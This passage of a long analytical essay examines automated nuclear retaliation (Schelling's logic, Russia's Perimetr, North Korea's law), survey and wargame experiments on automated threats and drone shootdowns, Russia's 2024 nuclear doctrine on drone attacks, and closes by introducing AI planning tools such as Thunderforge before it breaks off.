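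A president would still have had to make that decision. Schelling also imagined a "little black box" that would start a war by itself if the rival took a specified action. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, quotes Schelling's reasoning that the more automatic the response, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". Johnson adds that a rival may find it less humiliating to back away from a machine than from another leader, because the crisis is no longer a contest of wills.

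But throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it go and still has time to turn. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A challenger deciding whether to cross a line can weigh the gain from crossing it (G), the damage if the other side retaliates (D), and the chance of retaliation (p). Crossing the line is worth G minus p × D on average, and holding back is worth zero, so a challenger who cares only about averages holds back when p × D is greater than G.

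Suppose G is 10 and D is 100, so p must exceed 0.1 for the threat to deter. If the challenger thinks a human leader has only a 0.05 chance of carrying out the threat, the expected damage is 5, which is less than G, and the threat fails. If an automated system raises the chance to 0.5, the expected damage is 50, so the challenger is deterred and the threat never has to be carried out.

Now suppose that the machine also has a 1% chance each year of launching a nuclear strike by mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

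Whether automating is worthwhile depends on how often rivals would have challenged the human leader. Each challenge carries a 5% chance of nuclear use, so a human leader who faces one challenge in ten years is clearly safer than the machine. Two challenges carry a combined chance of about 9.8%, roughly the same as the machine's. On these invented numbers, a state that expects fewer than two serious challenges a decade makes nuclear war more likely by automating, although it keeps whatever the challengers would have taken.

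In this example, 0.5 is also more than the state needs. A leader who could raise p from 0.05 to 0.15 by other means, such as a blunt public warning, would deter the same challenger without the risk of a false launch. The leader could also switch the machine on only in a crisis. Two weeks of operation at the same error rate would carry a risk of about 0.04%. But the error rate would probably be higher in a crisis, when aircraft are flying near borders and sensors have the most to misread.

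### Perimetr

The Soviet Union built the system closest to Schelling's black box. Its planners feared that an American strike would kill the leadership and cut the links to the missile forces before anyone could order retaliation. Their solution included Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand, which went on duty in January 1985.

Newspapers often describe Perimetr as a computer that can launch Russia's whole arsenal. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes it as one of several backup channels for sending a launch order, within a larger system of command. Pavel Podvig is a leading independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces. By his account, retaliation after a strike on the leadership would go as follows:

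1. The early-warning system reports an attack, and the leadership issues a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order later.
2. Protected command posts wait for that order.
3. If a command post loses contact with the leadership and has confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Russian soil, it can issue the order itself.
4. Perimetr's command missiles fly over the country and broadcast the order. Surviving missiles in silos then launch without any action by their crews.

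The last step is automatic. The argument is about the third step, where officers in a bunker have traditionally made the decision. Soviet designers considered a version in which the command missiles would launch unless someone stopped them within a set time. They dropped it because they feared nobody could stop the process, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*.

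In a 1985 memorandum, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Soviet Communist Party's defence industry department, complained that colleagues had paid too little attention to a proposal for fully automatic retaliation. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) explains that the leadership would have switched the system to automatic when war seemed close and officially told the adversary. The proposal followed Schelling's logic almost exactly, including the announcement, but the memorandum shows that the Soviet Union had not adopted it.

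The question came up again in September 2026, when three news organisations published an investigation of a command bunker under a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) traces purchases for the site between 2018 and 2024, including enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, has written that the system can now operate in both an "automated" mode, in which an officer makes the final decision, and an "automatic" mode, which requires no further human decision once the leadership switches the system on.

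Podvig agrees that Russia has upgraded the bunker but rejects the word "reactivated", since Russia never switched the system off. He also says the technical ability to run it automatically existed in the 1980s. In his view, it makes little difference whether an officer deep in a mountain triggers the system on seeing a red light or a wire from the light does so automatically. He worries more about the first step, where software already helps judge whether an attack is under way.

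People have caught errors at that step before. The rocket forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error, so the incident only partly supports Podvig's point that an officer trained to obey the red light provides little protection.

### Who knew about it

If the Soviet Union meant Perimetr to frighten the United States, it is strange that it kept the system secret. In November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles flying 40 minutes apart and took this for an ordinary test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) revealed that it had been a rehearsal of Perimetr. By then the system had been on duty for almost nine years, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) joked about the same problem, with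 a doomsday machine that the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about.

A secret system can still reduce the risk of war by reassuring the leader who has it. If a warning of incoming missiles arrives, a leader who trusts that retaliation is assured can wait to find out whether the warning is real. Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine* describes this as a safeguard against hasty decisions. The argument is good, but it depends on the leader's confidence in the system and does not bear on whether threats are credible.

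Russia has since become more open about Perimetr. The commander of its missile forces confirmed in a 2011 interview that the system existed and was on duty, as Adevărul recounts in *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, publicly told President Trump to remember the Dead Hand. Trump replied by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines. One angry exchange on social media is a poor test of deterrence, but the reminder clearly did not produce the caution the theory predicts.

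North Korea has gone further and put an automatic response into law. If an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". This sentence has been in the nuclear policy law since September 2022. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* places it in Article 3, although Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* presents it as a constitutional change of 2026.

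Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* reports that Article 89 of the revised constitution lets Kim Jong Un delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a military command. "Automatically" in the law may therefore describe officers with standing orders rather than a computer that launches the missiles. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* suggests that the aim is to convince South Korea and the United States that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

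That threat is easier to believe than most nuclear threats. Officers whose leader is dead and whose country is under attack have less to lose by retaliating than a president who could still save New York by holding back. The law may therefore add to deterrence even if no automated system would launch the weapons. It would also be dangerous in a conventional war, because a missile aimed at an ordinary headquarters could look like an attack on nuclear command, a risk similar to the one Posen described between NATO and the Soviet Union.

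### The experiments

No historical record of automated nuclear threats exists, so Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz used survey experiments in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). They asked British people, including members of Parliament, to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain would have a duty to help defend it.

In the scenario, Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other he adds that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if they detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

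In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the general public each read one of the two versions. The automated version stated that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. For the second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line and its counterpart in the human version. This made the two threats sound more alike and allowed for the possibility that real systems might include an override.

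The third study, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament. Because the group was so small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Both used the milder wording of the second study.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No clear difference | About 9 points higher |
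| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. Automation had no clear effect on how threatening people found Russia, or on their support for military spending or for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected a backlash on all three. They think a nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed these opinions close to their limits.

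MPs were less willing to cross the line when a machine was in charge, even though they put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat at about 39% in both versions. The formula doesn't explain this difference, because p, D and G were the same in both. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

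The second explanation resembles Johnson's point about losing face. If it is right, automation influenced the MPs by making retreat easier to defend, which is not the effect Schelling expected. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. The effect is also small, since nine points in a group of 117 is about ten people. A gap of that size would appear only about 2% of the time if automation made no difference.

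How explicit the threat was also mattered. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports results for a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to attack but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 54% of the public would have crossed the line after the vague warning, compared with 45% after an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or under Putin's control. Among MPs, moving from the vague warning to an explicit threat under Putin's control shifted opinion by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, about twice the further shift of 0.18 points from automating the explicit threat.

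This experiment provides some of the best evidence that the wording of a threat affects how willing people are to resist it. Its evidence on automation is less clear. In the automated version, Putin announces the automated system and intelligence agencies confirm it, so the experiment cannot show what effect the announcement would have alone.

### Belief, bluffing and aggression

In a real crisis, the other side would have no confirmation that an automated launch system was switched on. A government could not prove it by publishing the software, because an enemy would search the code for weaknesses. It would also have a strong incentive to bluff, since pretending to have automated its missiles would bring the same benefit without the risk of a false launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) raise both problems in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, but they still think a claim could work without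 being fully believed, particularly if it came from a government that was losing a war or did not trust its own officers.

Judging by the earlier numbers, they appear to be right for small stakes and wrong for large ones. If the challenger thinks the machine might be a bluff, p lies somewhere between the human's 0.05 and the machine's 0.5. With a gain of 10, the challenger holds back if it thinks the claim has at least about an 11% chance of being true. With a gain of 40, that threshold rises to about 78%. Doubt therefore weakens an automated threat most when the challenger cares most about the outcome, which is also when war is most likely.

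Answering a survey is also very different from facing a crisis. The MPs had no intelligence briefings, calls from allies or arguments with colleagues, and they knew that Estonia was safe. Real leaders might be more frightened or more stubborn. Few MPs are experts on nuclear strategy, and most would not take part in the decision. The studies covered only one country and one scenario.

History gives some reason to doubt that the effect would be large. In a 2017 book on past nuclear threats, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that such threats helped states do more than defend themselves. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the loss. India fought and took most of the ground back. But no state in Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases had automated its threat, so these failures don't rule out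 the effect Schwartz and Horowitz found.

A more basic weakness in the case that automation prevents war is that a system that makes a defender's threats more believable does the same for an aggressor's. In the experiments' scenario, Russia has already seized Estonia, and the automated threat is meant to stop NATO from taking it back. The formula applies equally well here, with NATO as the "challenger" and G as the value of freeing Estonia. If automated threats worked reliably, they might encourage more invasions as well as discourage responses to them.

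Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automating nuclear weapons. They warn that such a system could malfunction, that hackers could trigger or disable it, and that officers might trust it too much to question a false alarm. They want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat, and nuclear states to protect their ability to retaliate so that they feel less need for a Dead Hand. They also favour a binding treaty against automatic launch, though they admit it might be impossible to verify.

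### The commitment trap and the case for ambiguity

A promise to respond can influence the government that makes it as well as the rival that hears it. In a 2000 article, *The Commitment Trap*, the political scientist Scott Sagan criticised the American habit of hinting that the United States might answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. The hints might help deter an attack, but if one came anyway, a president might feel forced to use nuclear weapons to protect the country's reputation, even when a conventional response made more sense.

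The Gulf War shows why leaders hint at nuclear use and how a vague threat can spare them from having to carry it out. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein promising the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or sponsored terrorism. The letter did not mention nuclear weapons, and Bush had privately decided not to use them. Iraq held back its chemical weapons but set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Bush could continue the conventional war without obviously breaking his word because the letter did not specify the response. With an automatic system, somebody would have had to decide in advance whether burning the wells would trigger it.

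Later evidence suggests that the trap is harder to escape when a threat is clear. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment by Michal Smetana and colleagues, who found that Americans punished a leader for abandoning an explicit nuclear threat but not for abandoning a vague one. Even after a clear threat, a leader can still back down. In 2012 President Obama called chemical weapons a "red line" in Syria. A year later he chose a deal to remove them instead of air strikes, and he was criticized for it for years.

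An automatic response would change the trap but not remove it. If leaders can switch the system off, they would have to break a public promise to do so, probably within minutes and while a rival watches. If they can't, concern for their reputation no longer affects what happens, because they have no decision left to make.

One argument for deliberate ambiguity is that it avoids this. The United States has never said definitely whether it would fight for Taiwan, which leaves a president free to judge the situation when it arises. Ambiguity can also deter small provocations better than a clear line. In the earlier example, State B pushed up to 5 when it knew that State A would retaliate at 6. If B thought the line might be anywhere between 4 and 8, a cautious B would stop at 3. The main argument against ambiguity is that a B willing to gamble would go to 7.

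The British surveys support the other side, since explicit threats worked better than vague ones. But compared with the vague warning, explicit nuclear threats also made the public more afraid of Russia, keener to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. A government that makes explicit threats may therefore win one crisis but face a better-armed opponent in the next.

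A country that automates its response needs to publish the conditions that trigger it. A rival can live with uncertainty about what a president might do, because a president can recognize an honest mistake and wait. A machine with a secret trigger would fire anyway. But publishing the conditions also tells anyone who wants a war between the two countries which signal to fake.

### Conventional weapons

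Schwartz and Horowitz leave it to future research whether their results apply to conventional weapons. The effect may be weaker there, because automation helps most when a threat would be suicidal to carry out. Sinking a few patrol boats in reply to an attack usually isn't suicidal, so rivals already find such a threat fairly believable when a person is in charge, and automating it adds less credibility.

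The damage is smaller too. If D is 15 and G is still 10, p must exceed two-thirds for the threat to work, so the automated threat that worked at 0.5 no longer does. A mistaken drone shot would also do much less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. This is one reason Schwartz and Horowitz, who oppose automating nuclear launch, accept more autonomy in drones with suitable safeguards.

The nuclear argument applies best to autonomous weapons when two nuclear powers confront each other over something small. A president might well hesitate to fire on Chinese ships over an uninhabited reef. A line of unmanned boats programmed to fire on anything that crosses it would fire without a further decision, so China might believe that threat even if it would not believe the president's. RAND's players tried something similar when they gave their forces more autonomy to show resolve, and it contributed to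 escalation they had not intended. Even if the boats were certain to fire first, the US government would still have to decide whether to keep fighting, and China might reason that losing a few robots would not draw the United States into a war as the deaths of the Berlin garrison would have.

Current policies would make it hard to guarantee even the first shot of an automatic response. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires procedures for switching functions off, and under China's papers, a weapon is acceptable only if humans can suspend it at any time. A commander who follows either policy can therefore still stop the response. Either government could claim in a crisis to have removed the override, but its rival would have to decide whether to believe that claim, given the earlier policy.

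## How attacks on and by unmanned systems change the threshold for retaliation

When a government loses a drone, no crew is killed or captured, so the government may be slower to retaliate. For the same reason, it may be more willing to send drones into dangerous areas, and its rival may be more willing to shoot them down.

Sacks argues that autonomous weapons make a large war more likely, because leaders who expect few casualties face weaker political resistance to escalatory operations. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that leaders use drones in disputes where they would not risk a crew, but are less likely to retaliate when a drone is shot down.

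Both claims could be right, and the chance of war then depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a state loses two crewed spy planes in a decade, and each loss has a 20% chance of starting a wider conflict. The chance of at least one such conflict is 36%. If the state switches to drones and each loss carries only a 3% risk, the chance is about 26% with ten losses in a decade. With fifteen, it is about 37%, slightly higher than with the crewed planes.

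Nobody knows how much unmanned systems change the threshold for retaliation. Most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted drones. It may not apply to autonomous weapons, because a state attacked by one can't be sure that anybody meant to attack it.

### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested how people respond to losing a drone by running the same crisis seven times with 28 people who had military experience. The participants played American planners at an air operations centre. Their ally Dakastan was in a territorial dispute with Katunia (both countries are fictional), and a Katunian missile had just brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace.

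Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned people to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams read that the aircraft was a remotely piloted MQ-1 Predator. The other three read that it was an MC-12 and that all four crew members had died.

All three teams with a dead crew recommended a military strike on Katunia, and none of the four drone teams did. With only seven games, this could be luck. But if three teams were going to recommend a strike regardless of the aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly the three with a dead crew is 1 in 35.

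After losing a drone, one team moved later flights away from the border, and another planned to escort them with fighters. The drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. But they also joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a crew talked about the dead Americans and never mentioned the price of the aircraft. Two of these three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. They still tried to limit the damage, and one team chose to hit a single missile site.

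The games did not separate the effect of attacking a crewed aircraft from the effect of killing people, because the crewed aircraft was also the one in which people died. A survey of 158 American officers separated them by telling some that the pilot had died and others that the pilot had survived and been rescued or captured. The officers then chose one of five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Officers therefore seem to regard shooting at a person as more serious than shooting at a machine, whatever happens to the person.

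The games had no opposing team, so Katunia could not take advantage of a mild response by shooting down more drones. The players were also members of the American military, and elected leaders might pay more attention to angry voters. Each team lost only one drone. Lin-Greenberg expects a state to lose patience if losses mount, and to do so sooner if it has few drones.

The seven games did not test whether states use force more readily when no crew is at risk, so Lin-Greenberg relies on other studies, which found that American officials and the public are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. He also ran a separate wargame on the decision to shoot drones down, which suggested that leaders are more prone to do so when they expect little retaliation. In this way, the number of incidents could rise towards the point where drones are no longer the safer choice.

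### What happened in real incidents

The closest real match to the wargame is a pair of shootdowns near the border between Turkey and Syria. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The jet's crew is the obvious explanation for the different responses, since the governments and the border were the same, but the incidents also differed in other ways. Russia never admitted that the drone was its own, which made it easy to ignore, and rebels on the ground killed one of the jet's two airmen as he parachuted down.

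On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a remotely piloted surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off that night. He wrote the next day that a general had told him about 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States instead carried out a cyberattack that made it harder for Iran to target oil tankers.

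The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes Trump's decision to call off the strikes on Iran to the aircraft being a drone. Trump's remark that a pilot on board would have made "a big, big difference" supports this. But he had approved the strikes knowing that nobody was on board, and several of his senior advisers reportedly favoured them. He changed his mind over the Iranian deaths they would cause, so he might have gone ahead with a strike on an empty radar station. He had also promised voters to keep out of wars in the Middle East.

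Iran may have chosen the drone because it was a safer target. An Iranian commander said Iran had decided not to shoot at an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with about 35 people aboard. Two days before the shootdown, the *Washington Post* reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had privately warned Iranian leaders that killing even one American service member would bring a military response. If both accounts are true, Iran could infer from the warning that killing an American would cross the threshold for retaliation, but that shooting down a drone probably would not.

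On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. One of them then hit the drone's propeller, and its American operators had to bring it down in the sea. The United States protested, published the video and continued its drone flights, though American officials told CNN that the drones were staying further south. One of Lin-Greenberg's teams had recommended a similar response.

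The United States might have responded to the MQ-9 collision in much the same way if the aircraft had been crewed. In September 2022, a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane carrying up to 30 people, also over the Black Sea. Britain accepted Russia's explanation of a technical malfunction, at least in public, and resumed the flights with fighter escorts. Nobody died in either incident, and neither the United States nor Britain wanted to fight a nuclear power over such an incident. The MQ-9 collision may also have been caused by bad flying, since a pilot who rammed a drone on purpose would have risked his own aircraft.

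About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. NATO fighters shot down up to four of them, Poland called for consultations with its allies, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern flank, but neither Poland nor its allies attacked Russia in response. Many of the drones were cheap decoys that follow a programmed route, so they were neither remotely piloted in the usual sense nor autonomous weapons that pick their own targets.

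When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace later that month, NATO pilots intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, as MIT points out. A drone therefore seems to lower the threshold for opening fire while raising the threshold for a wider response. The contrast could also be because the jets left after about 12 minutes and were not flying towards anything, whereas the drones went deep into Poland and could have been carrying explosives. Russia denied aiming at Poland, Belarus blamed jamming, and nobody died, so the allies had several reasons to do no more than shoot the drones down.

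The incidents fit Lin-Greenberg's account of restraint, but less closely than his wargames do. Trump came within minutes of a strike in response to an attack on a drone, and Britain did very little about a missile fired towards 30 people.

### When a machine kills by mistake

None of these incidents involved a weapon that selected its own target, and no known crisis between states has started with one. The evidence on how governments would respond to such a weapon comes from surveys.

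Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, asked American national security experts about accidents in which a rival's forces killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more deserved when the accident involved an AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators. One would expect the opposite if people blamed the machine and excused its owner. The experts may have held the rival responsible for fielding a weapon it could not control, though willingness to retaliate is only an indirect measure of blame.

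James Igoe Walsh measured blame directly in an earlier experiment, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015). He found that Americans still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused a bad outcome, and also blamed its designers and programmers. His subjects were judging their own side, and people are unlikely to be more lenient toward a foreign government.

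When an Iraqi pilot mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987, Iraq apologised and the United States did not retaliate. The Reagan administration had political reasons to forgive Iraq, which was fighting Iran, a country the administration disliked more. But people also know from experience that a frightened or confused pilot can misidentify a ship. A government whose autonomous boat sinks a patrol vessel would have to persuade the other country that the software had failed, and the best evidence would be code and sensor records that the government wants to keep secret.

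Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Governments would use it to share information about how they deploy military systems that rely on machine learning. Regular exchanges could make a government's explanation of an accident more believable, but they would be of little use if they began only after the accident.

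Fear of accidents may also make leaders slower to use autonomous weapons than remotely piloted ones, even though neither puts a crew at risk. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about targeting risks. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Sacks's argument about weaker political resistance may therefore apply better to remotely piloted drones, unless voters come to trust autonomous weapons.

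### Russia's nuclear condition for drones

Unlike most governments, Russia has published a rule on how it would respond to a drone attack, which it added to its nuclear doctrine. Vladimir Putin announced the main changes to the doctrine on 25 September 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*. He approved the new text on 19 November.

The table compares the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) with CNA's English translation of the earlier version, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020).

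| What might lead to nuclear use | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | "The very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | "A critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, with Belarus covered too |
| Ballistic missiles | Reliable information that they are attacking Russia or its allies | Unchanged |
| Aircraft, cruise missiles and drones | No such condition | Reliable data on a "massive launch" and on their crossing Russia's border |
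| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | Not covered | Counts as a joint attack by both |

The condition on mass launches applies before anything hits the ground. Russian planners cannot tell on radar whether a cruise missile carries a nuclear warhead, so they have some reason to worry about hundreds arriving together. The text does not distinguish between crewed aircraft, remotely piloted drones and autonomous ones. It also gives no number for "massive", and one of Russia's stated principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use.

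It is unclear whether a mass launch alone would meet Russia's conditions for using nuclear weapons. In one paragraph, Russia reserves the right to use them only in response to an attack with weapons of mass destruction or a conventional attack that creates a critical threat. The next paragraph lists a mass launch as a separate condition that allows nuclear use. A large but fairly harmless drone raid would meet the condition in the second paragraph but not those in the first. Russia does not promise to respond in either paragraph, and the president makes the decision.

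Ukraine has since tested the condition many times. On 30 September 2024, after Putin's announcement but before he signed the text, a journalist asked the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, about a weekend in which Russia said it had shot down 125 drones. Peskov said the attacks should not be linked to nuclear strikes, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kremlin on possibility of nuclear strike after drone attacks on Russia* (2024).

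The raids then grew roughly tenfold. The Associated Press' *Ukraine fires over 1,000 drones at Russia* reports that hundreds of drones headed for Moscow on 20 September 2026, in what the city's mayor called the largest drone attack on the capital. Russia counted 1,336 drones in one night in November, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). These were massive launches across the border by any ordinary meaning of the words, but Russia had not used a nuclear weapon by early December.

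After a large attack on Moscow in May 2026, a Russian television journalist asked Kremlin spokesman Peskov whether it showed that "a nuclear power can be bitten", according to NV's *Kremlin downplays nuclear rhetoric after large-scale attack on Moscow*. Peskov answered that nobody must threaten the existence of a nuclear power, and The Public's *Following the drone attacks on Moscow* adds that he agreed when asked if this was the most serious threat. A threat to the state's existence was Russia's 2020 standard for nuclear use. Peskov was still using it to explain why Russia would not respond with nuclear weapons, eighteen months after Russia had replaced it with looser wording.

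In June 2026, Putin also responded to the drone campaign by promising a large upgrade of air defences, according to Channel 8's *Putin Vows to Bolster Air Defenses After Ukrainian Drones Strike*. In mid-August, hundreds of drones attacked the Moscow region in a night of raids that killed at least six people in Russia, according to DW's *Ukraine launches one of its largest attacks of war* (2026). Two days later, Moscow warned that Ukraine's reported use of British drones on Russian soil would have consequences. Under the doctrine, British support could make such an attack a joint one by Ukraine and a nuclear power. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would continue to stand by Ukraine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Moscow region is hit by a drone blitz* (2026).

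Russia has also fired the Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable ballistic missile, with conventional warheads. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026) lists three uses by late May 2026, the first two days after Putin signed the doctrine. Russia's defence ministry presented the second, in January 2026, as retaliation for a drone attack on one of Putin's residences. Ukraine denied the attack had happened, and Peskov had refused to provide evidence, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to share evidence of alleged Ukrainian drone strike* (2025). The claim may have been a pretext. If so, Russian officials apparently thought an attack on the president's home was a better justification than a large number of drones.

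Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers in June 2025 probably came closest to the nuclear threshold. Ukrainian operators launched small drones from trucks inside Russia and steered them over mobile phone networks, with software to help if the signal failed. Because Ukraine had smuggled the drones into Russia, they did not fly across the border, so Russia's condition on mass launches arguably did not apply. But Russia also lists attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response, and bombers that carry nuclear weapons arguably qualify. Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

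The simplest explanation for this restraint is that Ukraine's drones, most of which carry small warheads, do not threaten Russia's survival. Nuclear use would also have cost Russia the goodwill of China and India. And the condition was probably aimed at NATO, whose aircraft and cruise missiles could do far more harm. It may have made some Western governments more careful about what they gave Ukraine, though British support in 2026 suggests any such effect was limited.

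So the change of wording had no visible effect on how Russia retaliated against drones, but it could still cause trouble later. NATO planners who have watched Russia tolerate more than 1,300 drones in a night might conclude that it would also tolerate a few hundred cruise missiles. But Russian officers might see those missiles as the start of a disarming strike, the situation the condition seems to have been written for.

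### Whether autonomy matters to the threshold

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) argues that using AI offensively does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, which she thinks depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties. But she thinks the speed and opacity of AI increase the risk that people will misjudge what is happening.

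Part of her evidence comes from a closed workshop in Washington, where experts considered how NATO should respond to a saturation attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming. Their next choices were conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought it would be politically unacceptable for NATO to disable the drones with the electromagnetic pulse from a small nuclear explosion.

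The workshop is weak evidence for the claim about AI because the experts did not consider an identical attack by drones without AI, which might have alarmed them slightly more or less. They were also choosing for NATO, and a Russian general facing a similar swarm over Kaliningrad could choose differently.

Attacks on American forces in the Middle East suggest that a drone attack is more likely to draw heavy retaliation if it kills people. Between October 2023 and late January 2024, militias backed by Iran attacked these forces more than 150 times, often with drones, and the United States replied with occasional limited strikes. On 28 January, a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Within a week, American aircraft had hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Deaths also changed the mood among players in RAND's wargame, who had mostly lost robots until then.

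Deaths do not always lead to retaliation, however. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed all 31 people aboard. President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but never attacked.

The surveys are evidence against the broadest version of Kunertova's claim. The officers Lin-Greenberg surveyed wanted a harsher response when the aircraft had a pilot, even if the pilot lived. The experts Lin-Greenberg and Horowitz surveyed were less forgiving of a fatal accident when AI was involved. Autonomy and the absence of a crew can therefore change how people respond to the same physical result. These differences probably matter most in small clashes, where leaders are choosing between a protest and an air strike. They are unlikely to decide whether a president uses nuclear weapons, because the survival of the country or its forces would matter much more.

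A threshold based on autonomy would also be hard to apply. An officer watching a drone on radar can't tell whether a person is flying it, it is following a programmed route, or it is looking for a target by itself, but the officer can see what it hits. Governments therefore have good reason to define their thresholds by targets and casualties. Such thresholds can be applied only after an attack, however, and states that fear a disarming strike will not want to wait. Russia's condition on mass launches reflects this fear.

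Kunertova recommends that NATO's members agree in advance on what would trigger a response, and give commanders authority to act without further approval when time is short. Agreed triggers would help allies avoid contradicting each other in a crisis. Advance authority is riskier, because a commander with permission to fire and two minutes to decide may not have time to ask how many people would die. Trump called off the strikes on Iran because he had time to ask that question.

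## What AI advisers do with written instructions about escalation

A commander with two minutes to decide may ask a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions in writing, what to do. The model receives doctrine, orders and the commander's question as text, so a researcher can change one sentence, rerun the same simulated crisis and count how often the advice changes, which nobody can do with a government.

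The US military is already buying such software. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists contracts including one for Thunderforge, a planning system, which the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team of Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Thunderforge is meant to draft operations plans and orders and to wargame courses of action, with a person overseeing it. Its first users would be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

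### How doctrine reaches a model

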